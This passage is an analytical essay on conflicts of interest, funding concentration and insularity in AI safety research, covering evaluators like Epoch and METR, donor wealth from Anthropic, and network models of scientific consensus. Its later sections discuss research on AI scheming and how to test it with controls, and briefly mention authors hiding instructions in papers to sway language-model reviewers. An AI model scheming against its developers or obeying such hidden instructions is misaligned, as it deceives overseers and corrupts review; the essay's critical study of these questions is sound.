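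More than 60 mathematicians helped write the FrontierMath problems, and they still didn't know about OpenAI's role after the o3 announcement, according to a forum post quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. An Epoch contractor complained publicly that contributors had not been informed. Fortune (2025) reported that Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, then apologised. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI acknowledged that its contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying. It had also failed to explain, when it announced the partnership, that OpenAI could see most of the problems and their solutions.

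In this case, OpenAI's money did affect what other people knew. Mathematicians agreed to work on the test, and its first readers judged it, without knowing an important fact. That doesn't show that o3's score was false or that OpenAI trained the model on the problems. OpenAI and Epoch had a verbal understanding that OpenAI would not do so. One reader of *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* argued that a written promise would be worth more, because breaking it would expose OpenAI to greater legal risk.

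Epoch responded by preparing 50 problems that OpenAI would own. OpenAI would see the questions but not the solutions. Epoch can test any company's models on FrontierMath and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the commissioned problems with anyone else, including a rival that suspects an error in them. Epoch has promised to publicly disclose company funding and access to data, and to tell future contributors about both before they start.

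METR avoids some of these difficulties by taking no money from AI companies. It also refuses donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of the leading companies, though it accepts significant free use of the companies' models. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, explains in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR competes with the companies for staff because the companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they train their models. A METR researcher may therefore be assessing former colleagues or a future employer. There seems to be no public evidence that such ties have softened a METR report.

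Evaluators can also leave to start businesses. Three people from Epoch founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate human work. Its plans alarmed some supporters of AI safety. One critic thought that research groups should consider what their staff might do after leaving, because a job gives people knowledge and contacts. Another replied that if a forecasting group hired only people worried about AI, its forecasts would reflect that worry. A rule that prevents one conflict of interest can make it harder to employ people who disagree.

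Anthropic has begun to plan for outside reviewers of its safety claims. The February 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage the risks of its models, requires these reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. In April the company let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the choice of reviewer, according to Signal and Syntax's *Anthropic updates its Responsible Scaling Policy to expand external review* (2026). The trust can therefore block a reviewer it considers too friendly to management. But the trust is part of Anthropic's governance, so the reviewer's independence depends partly on the trustees' independence.

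### Donors whose wealth is in AI companies

A reviewer who owns no Anthropic shares could still hope for donations from people who do. By November 2026 Anthropic had gone public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity was worth $112 billion at the opening share price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story published by KSL. In February, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* had put the same pledge at about $38 billion.

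UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* relays estimates by TechCrunch of three other sources of money:

- about $80 billion in shares held by Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund
- about $23 billion in pledges from employees
- about $53 billion that Anthropic would add to match those pledges.

Much of this will go to causes other than AI safety, and the totals will change with the share price. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Even so, 1% of the $156 billion would be $1.56 billion, not far below the roughly $1.85 billion listed in Manifund's table for philanthropic funding of AI safety in 2026.

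Anthropic matches employees' gifts of shares three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. A nonprofit that annoys one longer-serving employee could therefore lose $4 million if that employee cancels a $1 million gift. Karnofsky, who led the work on the 2026 policy, noted that Anthropic's staff could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to review the company. METR refuses such gifts, which removes the direct link, but a pooled fund that takes money from Anthropic employees could still support METR, and METR might not know how much of the grant came from them.

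The worry for the wider field is that these donors will favour work that suits the company. In the same post, Karnofsky argued for ways to get companies to reduce risks without slowing down, an argument critics consider motivated reasoning. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* argues that this could happen without coordination between employees. They hear similar information, know the same people, use the same advisers and all benefit if Anthropic succeeds, so their separate choices may favour the same kinds of work. The essay acknowledges objections, including that drug company employees often support critics of the industry.

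Suppose one group helps companies add safety measures and another campaigns to slow those companies down, and each has $10 million a year. New donors then give $1 billion, 95% of it to the first group. The campaigners' income rises to $60 million, but their share of the total falls from half to 6%. Nobody has punished the campaigners, and they can do more than before, but the first group now has 16 times as much to spend on hiring and publicity.

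There is little evidence so far that AI wealth has distorted giving in this way. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group because it serves Anthropic's interests. But a funder might also refuse because it doubts the group's methods, and the refusal alone doesn't show which reason applied. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, has given $10 million to MIRI, which wants governments to halt development of the systems Anthropic hopes to build. His gift is a strong counterexample, but a single gift is weak evidence of what thousands of new donors will do.

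Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally, according to a spokesperson whom KSL cites. This means they no longer stand to gain privately, but the nonprofit will have more to give away when Anthropic does well if it still holds the shares. The OpenAI Foundation has a stronger version of this conflict because it also appoints OpenAI's board.

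### Safeguards

No single rule deals with all of these conflicts. The table shows the main safeguards and gives examples of who has adopted them.

| Safeguard | What it helps to prevent | What it leaves | Adopted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure to colleagues | Approvers mistaking a friend's advice for a neutral view | Outsiders still can't check | Coefficient Giving |
| Public disclosure | Outsiders trusting a decision or result too much | The original bias | Epoch AI, for future company funding |
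| Recusal | Someone with a strong tie making the decision | Colleagues may do that person a favour | Coefficient Giving, case by case |
| Outside reviewer | One insider's opinion settling the matter | Any bias the reviewer shares | Coefficient Giving for some grants; Anthropic for some risk reports |
| Refusing company money | An evaluator relying on the company for income | Reliance on it for access | METR |
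| Mixed income | One funder being able to close an institute | Funders with the same advisers or source of wealth | FAR.AI |

Grantmakers disagree about how much to publish. The Long-Term Future Fund's draft policy, *Request for Feedback*, took nearly the opposite approach to Open Philanthropy's. The fund wanted few conflicts to block a grant or exclude a fund member completely, and in return it planned to be very open about them. A fund member would have to withdraw if they were in a romantic or sexual relationship with the applicant, or had been within the past year. *COI policies for grantmakers* suggests protecting privacy by labelling a conflict "moderate" or "high" without giving details. A funder could publish the label and the safeguard it used, which would tell readers much of what they need to know without revealing private relationships.

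Recusal works best when someone else can take over. Suppose each qualified grantmaker has an independent 50% chance of being close to a particular applicant. With six grantmakers, the chance that all of them have a conflict is under 2%, but with two it is 25%. Coefficient Giving considers whether other reviewers are available when it chooses a safeguard, so a shortage of grantmakers may also weaken protection against conflicts. One compromise is to let the person with the tie share what they know but not vote.

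Coefficient's current rules would probably have changed how it handled the 2017 grant. Its legal team reviews investigators' ties, and staff may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list. Coefficient also discourages staff from joining grantees' boards, because a board member owes loyalty to the grantee, and suggests that they attend as observers instead. But in a discussion of *COI policies for grantmakers*, one reader pointed out that funders elsewhere often take a board seat to gain some control over a large grant, which was the purpose of Karnofsky's seat. His engagement and his housemates were a better reason than the board seat to ask someone without those ties to assess the application.

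Funders could measure whether personal ties affect their decisions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund already records how highly each evaluator values each applicant. If evaluators also recorded their ties to applicants, the fund could check whether they rated friends' projects higher than other evaluators did. Suppose friends rated a group of projects 8 out of 10 on average, and other evaluators rated the same projects 6. The gap could come from favouritism or from friends' better knowledge of the applicants, so the fund would have to follow the projects for a few years. If they did no better than other projects that evaluators without ties had rated 6, the extra two points were probably favouritism.

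## Whether a close-knit field settles too early on its ideas

Impartial evaluators can still all misjudge the same project because they have read the same papers and learned from the same people. Insularity is the degree to which researchers work with, read, and are reviewed by only their own group. It differs from funding concentration, since a field with 50 donors is still insular if everyone in it relies on the same few sources. Regular testing of results by outsiders keeps a field from being insular, even if it has only one donor.

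The worry is that an insular field will drop a good idea too soon. The argument has three premises:

1. Members learn from the same sources and review one another's work, so they tend to make the same mistakes and overlook them in review.
2. Members are in close contact, so an early result soon reaches everyone.
3. Once everyone has dropped an approach, nobody produces the evidence that could bring it back.

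If all three hold, the group may settle on a worse approach while a better one is still available. This is more likely when researchers tailor proposals to a funder or hesitate to criticise a friend, but it could happen even if nobody did either.

The first two premises describe different problems. The first is that reviewers may share blind spots. If each of three reviewers has a 30% chance of missing an error, and their blind spots are unrelated, all three miss it 2.7% of the time. If they have the same blind spot, all three miss it 30% of the time, and adding more reviewers from the same group doesn't help. The second is that researchers who all reason well may still have the bad luck to see the same misleading result before anyone has tested the alternative properly.

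### How careful researchers can drop the better method

The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied the problem of bad luck in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, first published in 2007. He adapted a model by two economists and simulated researchers who choose between two methods, such as an old drug and a new one. The simulation works like this:

1. The old method succeeds 50% of the time, and everyone knows it. The new one succeeds 50.1% of the time, but the researchers know only that its rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%.
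2. Each researcher starts with a random level of confidence, between 0 and 1, that the new method is better.
3. In each round, researchers whose confidence is above 0.5 try the new method 1,000 times. The others use the old one.
4. Researchers see their own results and those of their neighbours in the network. They then revise their confidence using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.
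5. The rounds continue until everyone uses the old method or everyone is almost certain that the new one is better.

In a complete network, all researchers see all results, while in a ring each sees only the results of two neighbours. Jonathan Weisberg reproduced the simulation with ten simulated researchers and found that they settled on the better method 89% of the time in the complete network and 97% of the time in the ring.

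The reason is that single batches of results are very noisy. A researcher who tries the new method 1,000 times should get about 501 successes, but chance typically moves the count by about 16 in either direction, so the new method looks worse than the old one in about 46% of batches even though it is better. Suppose five of the ten researchers are testing it and together get 2,440 successes instead of the expected 2,505. In a complete network, everyone whose confidence in the new method was below about 62% abandons it. If that includes all five, research on it stops for good. In a ring, each researcher sees at most three batches, so some are likely to miss the worst results and keep testing. The others can return to the new method after seeing their later results.

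Zollman's real-world example is research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 a prominent gastroenterologist named Palmer examined tissue from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach, but he had used a stain that doesn't show the relevant bacterium well. Most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers and concentrated on stomach acid. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, began treating patients with antibiotics in 1958, apparently successfully, but he couldn't get his results published and the authorities eventually fined him. Robin Warren saw the bacterium in a human stomach in 1979, and he and Barry Marshall won a Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing that it causes most ulcers.

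Palmer's study was careful, and it was reasonable to trust it. Medicine made this kind of mistake even though it had journals, outside reviewers and far more researchers than AI safety has today, so having these does not guarantee that a field will avoid it.

Zollman later found that stubbornness can have the same benefit as isolation. When the simulated researchers start with very firm beliefs, one bad batch of results no longer changes their minds, and the complete network does best. A ring of stubborn researchers does badly because its members need a lot of evidence to change their minds but receive very little. Many such groups still disagree after 10,000 rounds. A group therefore benefits from disagreement that lasts long enough for members to test the alternatives and then ends. Smaldino, Moser and colleagues argue in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving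 Collective Problem Solving* that many ways of improving group decisions work by prolonging this kind of temporary disagreement.

There is some evidence from real people too. Stafford's *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)* describes an experiment in which groups looked for good solutions to a problem. Members who could see one another's answers throughout explored too few possibilities. Those who saw them only every third round explored more on their own and still copied good answers when somebody found them.

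### When less contact only slows research

The ring's advantage over the complete network depends heavily on the numbers Zollman chose. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) reran the simulation with many other values. With ten researchers and 1,000 trials each per round, the advantage fell below two percentage points when the new method succeeded 51% of the time, and vanished at 52.5%. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network was right 99.12% of the time and the ring 100%, but the complete network took an average of 20 rounds to reach the right answer and the ring took 1,977.

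Less contact therefore helps only when the two methods are almost equally good, there are few researchers and each batch of data is small. Otherwise it slows research down. In a 2016 preprint, Rosenstock and colleagues called reducing contact "a robustly poor recommendation". They left that phrase out of the published version's abstract, and their simulations of Zollman's model never showed the ring to be less accurate than the complete network.

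In some related models, more contact between researchers is better. In one, researchers sometimes try the method they think is worse. In another, some people push their own view whatever the evidence, and honest researchers resist them better when they can see more of one another's results. The second model is relevant to AI safety because companies have a commercial interest in what researchers conclude.

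Whether AI safety meets the conditions for Zollman's effect depends on the research question. A researcher who wants to know if a filter stops known attacks on a chatbot can run thousands of tests in a day, so a misleading result won't last long. It is much harder to find out whether a training method would keep a system far more capable than today's under control, because nobody has such a system to test. Few people have worked on this problem. The reader who objected to MIRI's pessimism in 2024 thought only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment. In a group that small, with so little direct evidence, a few discouraging results could end a promising line of work.

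Even there, the model doesn't support keeping researchers apart. If very powerful AI may be only a few years away, the field doesn't have time for a method that takes 99 times as many rounds. A funder could get most of the benefit by paying a few people to continue with an unpopular approach for a fixed period and publish everything they find. They would act like Zollman's stubborn researchers, and everyone else could still learn from their results.

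The model also leaves out the first premise of the argument. The researchers in the model sometimes get misleading results by chance, but they never misread their data. If everyone in a real field makes the same faulty assumption, larger samples will only make them more confident in the wrong answer.

### Who enters a field when its leader dies

People who don't share a field's assumptions could correct them, but they may stay away while its leaders dominate it. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019) by studying eminent life scientists who died early. Early deaths suit this test because their timing has little to do with how well the field's ideas are doing.

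After the leader of a field died, their collaborators published less in that field and other scientists published more. In a working paper covering 452 deaths, Azoulay and colleagues estimate that non-collaborators' output in the field rose by 8.6% on average. These additional articles drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Many of their authors had not worked in the field before.

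In the working paper, Azoulay and colleagues report that intellectual, social and resource barriers kept the newcomers out of some fields, and that they entered only where they met less hostility to outside ideas. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that star scientists tend to hold on to their positions "a bit too long". The 8.6% increase is modest, though, and a highly cited article isn't necessarily correct. Some outsiders may also have stayed away because they thought the leader was already doing the work well.

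If the same is true of AI safety, growth in numbers is weak evidence that new ideas are entering the field. Transformer reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years. But fellows learn the subject from established researchers, often while working on the mentor's own agenda, so they resemble the collaborators in the study more than the outsiders. The economists at Yale and MIT who won an Alignment Project grant are closer to the outsiders Azoulay and colleagues described. The number of researchers who brought a method from another discipline and still use it after three years would be a better measure of the field's openness than the number of applications.

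### How separate AI safety is from AI ethics

AI ethics researchers, who study present harms such as biased algorithms, are the most obvious candidates to challenge AI safety's assumptions. Some argue that talk of future catastrophe diverts money and attention from people AI already harms. Some engineers reply that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague to guide anyone building a model.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model check the matches. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They classed papers with only safety keywords as pure safety, those with only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the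 remaining 9.5% as mixed. They scored each author in the same way, based on all of that author's papers.

To see who works with whom, they linked people who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were within safety or within ethics. If two groups of similar size mixed at random, the figure would be about 50%.

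The 83.1% is hard to interpret because 51% of the authors in this network were mixed. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' were within their own group. The three percentages are exactly consistent with a calculation that used only two groups, which means that it either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to one side. Leaving them out would exclude the people who cross the divide, while assigning them to a side would mean that many of the collaborations in the 83.1% were not between specialists.

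The method itself also produces some of the separation. People who write a safety paper together all get a safety score from it, so co-authors tend to have similar labels even if they don't choose each other by field. Someone who writes one paper with a safety group and another with an ethics group counts as mixed.

Roytburg and Miller also looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher. The most connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, were on 58% of these chains. A comparison with chance weakens this as evidence that a handful of people hold the field together. For that comparison, shown in the last column of the table, Roytburg and Miller kept the network as it was and shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random.

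| Measure | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Chains that pass through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Chains that pass through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs within five steps of each other | 16.9% | 21.5% |

Most of the concentration would exist even if the labels were shuffled, because a few people in this network have written papers with many others. Removing the 100 most connected authors cuts the top 1%'s share to zero whether or not the labels are shuffled. The last row is better evidence of a divide, because fewer pairs are within reach of each other than would be expected by chance, though the gap is under five percentage points.

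The study probably shows a real separation between two academic literatures, but it is weaker evidence about the close-knit community that funders and fellowships have built. It counts 9,634 authors as pure safety, nearly nine times McAleese's estimate of the whole field in 2025. Many of them presumably study robustness or security and don't think of themselves as part of that community. The collection also leaves out preprints and forum posts, where the community publishes much of its work, as well as journals and company reports. Nor does a co-authorship network show who reads whom, and a safety researcher could learn a great deal from ethics papers without writing one.

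Whether the divide is a fault depends partly on how one defines the field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count research on bias as AI safety, so for them the two groups are halves of one field that hardly work together. On the narrow definition, the groups belong to separate but related fields, which often have few joint papers. Governments use both definitions. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, contrasts a 2022 White House document, which treats discrimination as a safety problem, with a Californian bill mainly about mass casualties and severe financial damage. Wang thinks the vagueness lets groups with different aims cooperate, but it can also hide their disagreement.

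### A shared culture and the evidence on scheming

Ahmed and colleagues argued in 2024 that people interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and the risk of human extinction have merged into a single "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They describe four practices that sustain it: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. A student might meet the arguments on a forum, take career advice from a group that accepts them, join a company where colleagues read the same forum, and write papers for the next student to read. Members also work in companies, universities and policy organisations, so the community's ideas spread well beyond it.

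This describes how ideas spread, and it would fit many successful disciplines. Economists also train their own students, advise them on careers, make forecasts and award prizes. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately did not study other communities in depth, so their work can't show that AI safety is more closed than AI ethics. By Roytburg and Miller's measure, the two are about equally closed. The four practices also differ in how much they protect a belief from criticism. A dated forecast can be publicly proved wrong, whereas career advice mostly reaches people who are already interested. Prizes can also invite criticism, as the FTX Future Fund's did.

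A more specific criticism concerns scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend while appearing to cooperate. In 2025 Summerfield and colleagues compared research on scheming with 1970s studies of ape language, in which researchers who hoped to find language read too much into what they saw. They had taught chimpanzees to use signs and reported that the animals could form sentences. But when one of the researchers, Herbert Terrace, studied film of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he concluded that most of the signing copied or responded to the teachers.

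Summerfield and colleagues, quoted in Transformer, see the same danger in AI safety. They accept that most researchers are sincerely worried about powerful AI, but think this worry makes them likely to over-interpret behaviour that looks rogue. Most of the papers come from a small, overlapping set of authors in a community that already expected very powerful AI soon. They write that this creates "an ever-present risk of researcher bias and ‘groupthink’".

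The authors' beliefs and friendships show that bias is possible, but not that it happened. Any new subject has few authors at first, and people seldom spend years studying a danger they don't believe in. AI experiments are also much easier to check than ape studies. Nobody could raise Nim again under different conditions, but another team can run the same test on the same model hundreds of times, then change one instruction and see whether the behaviour disappears. That works only if the original researchers publish their prompts and transcripts and the model is still available.

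Bias can also lead companies to understate risks. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. If worried researchers overstate scheming and companies hold back evidence of it, the published record could be wrong in either direction.

Sigal Samuel, a reporter at Vox, explained that Summerfield and colleagues want stricter methods because they take the risk of scheming seriously. The obvious remedy, which ape researchers also needed, is to add a control condition in which the model has no reason to scheme, and to use judges who don't know which transcripts are from the control. If the judges find as much "scheming" in the control transcripts as in the others, the original interpretation was wrong.

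### Is interpretability too popular?

In interpretability research, it is hard to tell a promising approach from a fashionable one. The number of preprints on the subject rose almost tenfold between 2021 and 2025. Researchers in one branch, mechanistic interpretability, try to work out step by step how a neural network computes its output. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge in this work "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them.

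The evidence for that explanation is mixed. The 2026 genealogy lists few grants for interpretability, which is hard to reconcile with a boom led by grantmakers. But it leaves out companies' spending on their own teams, so Anthropic could have a large influence that the genealogy doesn't show. Interpretability also has practical attractions. A student can do it on a small open-weight model without a company's permission, and some of its leading researchers take on many fellows.

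Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, and her co-author Sarah Wiegreffe described the incentives in a 2024 paper: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." They were writing about academics who had studied language models for years and adopted the new label because students wanted supervisors. That demand helped spread the approach without anyone needing to direct it.

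Other researchers in natural language processing, the older field that studies how computers handle language, complain that newcomers ignore its conferences and so "reinvent" or "rediscover" its methods. This insularity wastes time even if interpretability is a good idea and the results are correct. For example, a team might spend six months developing a technique that somebody published years earlier.

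In late 2025, Transformer reported that Google DeepMind was scaling down part of its research on mechanistic interpretability, which is some evidence that the field can abandon a favourite approach. The field was correcting itself if other researchers examined DeepMind's reasons and ran their own tests. If they left because DeepMind had left, they were following a leader again, as ulcer researchers did when they dropped the right idea.

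A direct test would be to plant a hidden fault in a model and see which methods find it. If interpretability tools regularly found faults that simpler tests missed, that would justify their popularity, whatever first caused it. Otherwise, the amount of work going into them would be hard to defend.

### Peer review and public argument

Many AI safety researchers avoid peer review, the usual academic check on such claims, and they have reasonable complaints about it. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years elsewhere. Reviewing is unpaid, and so many computer scientists have handed it to ChatGPT that ICML, a major machine learning conference, extended its ethics statement to condemn the practice. ICML also banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers to get a favourable review from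 a language model. Machine learning researchers generally now read one another's preprints long before a conference accepts them.

AI safety researchers publish some of their work mainly, or at least first, on LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. Anyone can read these sites, and posts can get detailed criticism within hours or days. A good critic there may improve a paper more than three overworked peer reviewers would. However, commenters choose what to read, and most of them already share the community's concerns. To join the Alignment Forum, even people who work on alignment professionally have to earn the trust of existing members, for instance by posting good alignment work on LessWrong. A statistician who has never heard of these sites is therefore unlikely to find a statistical mistake in a post.

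The pace of AI doesn't fully explain why researchers outside universities stay away from academic venues. In 2023 David Krueger, the Montreal professor, listed the reasons they had given him: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it. Only being busy has much to do with the pace of AI, and the first reason is close to a definition of insularity.

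Academics helped to create the separation, though each side has given the other reasons to stay away. Until recently, Krueger said, most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe", and Saphra compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Alignment researchers who expected that reception had little reason to spend months on a submission. Krueger has also written that unsupported claims on LessWrong lead some established academics to think its users are confident because they know so little.

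The best defence of the field is that its members argue in public, often harshly, which they would not do if everyone felt obliged to agree. MIRI published a staff member's dissent alongside its new strategy. Forum users have attacked the largest funder's grants, its staff's appeal for applicants and the evidence behind the best-known fellowships, and people from the organisations concerned have often replied. Hendrycks himself runs a well-known safety organisation. Some of the field's members want to halt the development of powerful AI, while others help to build it.

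A community can argue fiercely about some questions and hardly at all about others. Two researchers may disagree about how best to control a very powerful AI system while both assume that one is coming soon. People who doubt that assumption are less likely to join the field, so it can go untested even when debate is lively. Outside reviewers are most useful for examining such shared assumptions and less necessary for technical disputes, where rival insiders are already eager to find mistakes.

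Researchers could get more outside criticism and still publish quickly. They could post each result immediately, and a funder could pay two specialists from outside the community to review it within a month and publish their findings. If each reviewer received, say, $2,000 per paper, reviewing 200 papers a year would cost $800,000, less than 0.1% of the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026.

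### Telling healthy agreement from groupthink

*Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023) notes that going along with others can be a sensible way to pool independent data, so agreement isn't a bad sign in itself. If 50 researchers have each tested a claim and agree about it, a newcomer would be foolish to ignore them. But if all 50 rely on the same experiment, their agreement adds almost no evidence beyond it. One could therefore check the support for a widely held belief, such as that a certain training method makes models deceptive, by tracing its citations back to the original experiments. The agreement would seem healthy if it rested on ten studies by unconnected teams, but not if it rested on a single study that everyone cites second-hand, even if that study later proved right.

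Another sign is a gap between what people say in public and what they think. An anonymous survey could ask researchers how promising they find each major approach and how promising they believe their colleagues find it. If 60% privately doubt an approach but most of them assume they are in a small minority, the apparent agreement comes partly from people keeping their doubts to themselves. The survey would have to include people who have left the field, since those who disagreed most may have been the first to leave.

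A third test would show whether insiders judge evidence by its conclusion. An organiser could write two versions of a short study with identical methods, one finding that a model schemes and the other that it doesn't. AI safety researchers and outside specialists would each review one version, chosen at random, and learn the purpose of the exercise afterwards. Suppose insiders rate the methods 7 out of 10 when the study finds scheming and 5 when it doesn't, while outsiders give both versions 6. The insiders' two-point gap would be good evidence of bias, because the methods are the same. If outsiders had a gap in the opposite direction, that would show that they are biased too.

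When a well-known result fails to hold up, a healthy field stops relying on it fairly soon, and a researcher can measure how quickly by tracking citations before and after the failure. The shift away from agent foundations is a less useful test because no decisive experiment prompted it. People may have changed their minds because of evidence from modern AI systems, or they may have moved to where the funding and jobs were.

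None of these tests can show whether a belief about systems that don't yet exist is true. For such beliefs, researchers could write down what they expect to see in the next generation of models and what would change their minds, and ask informed critics to do the same. If the community's predictions did no better than the critics' over several generations, its members would have good reason to trust their shared assumptions less.
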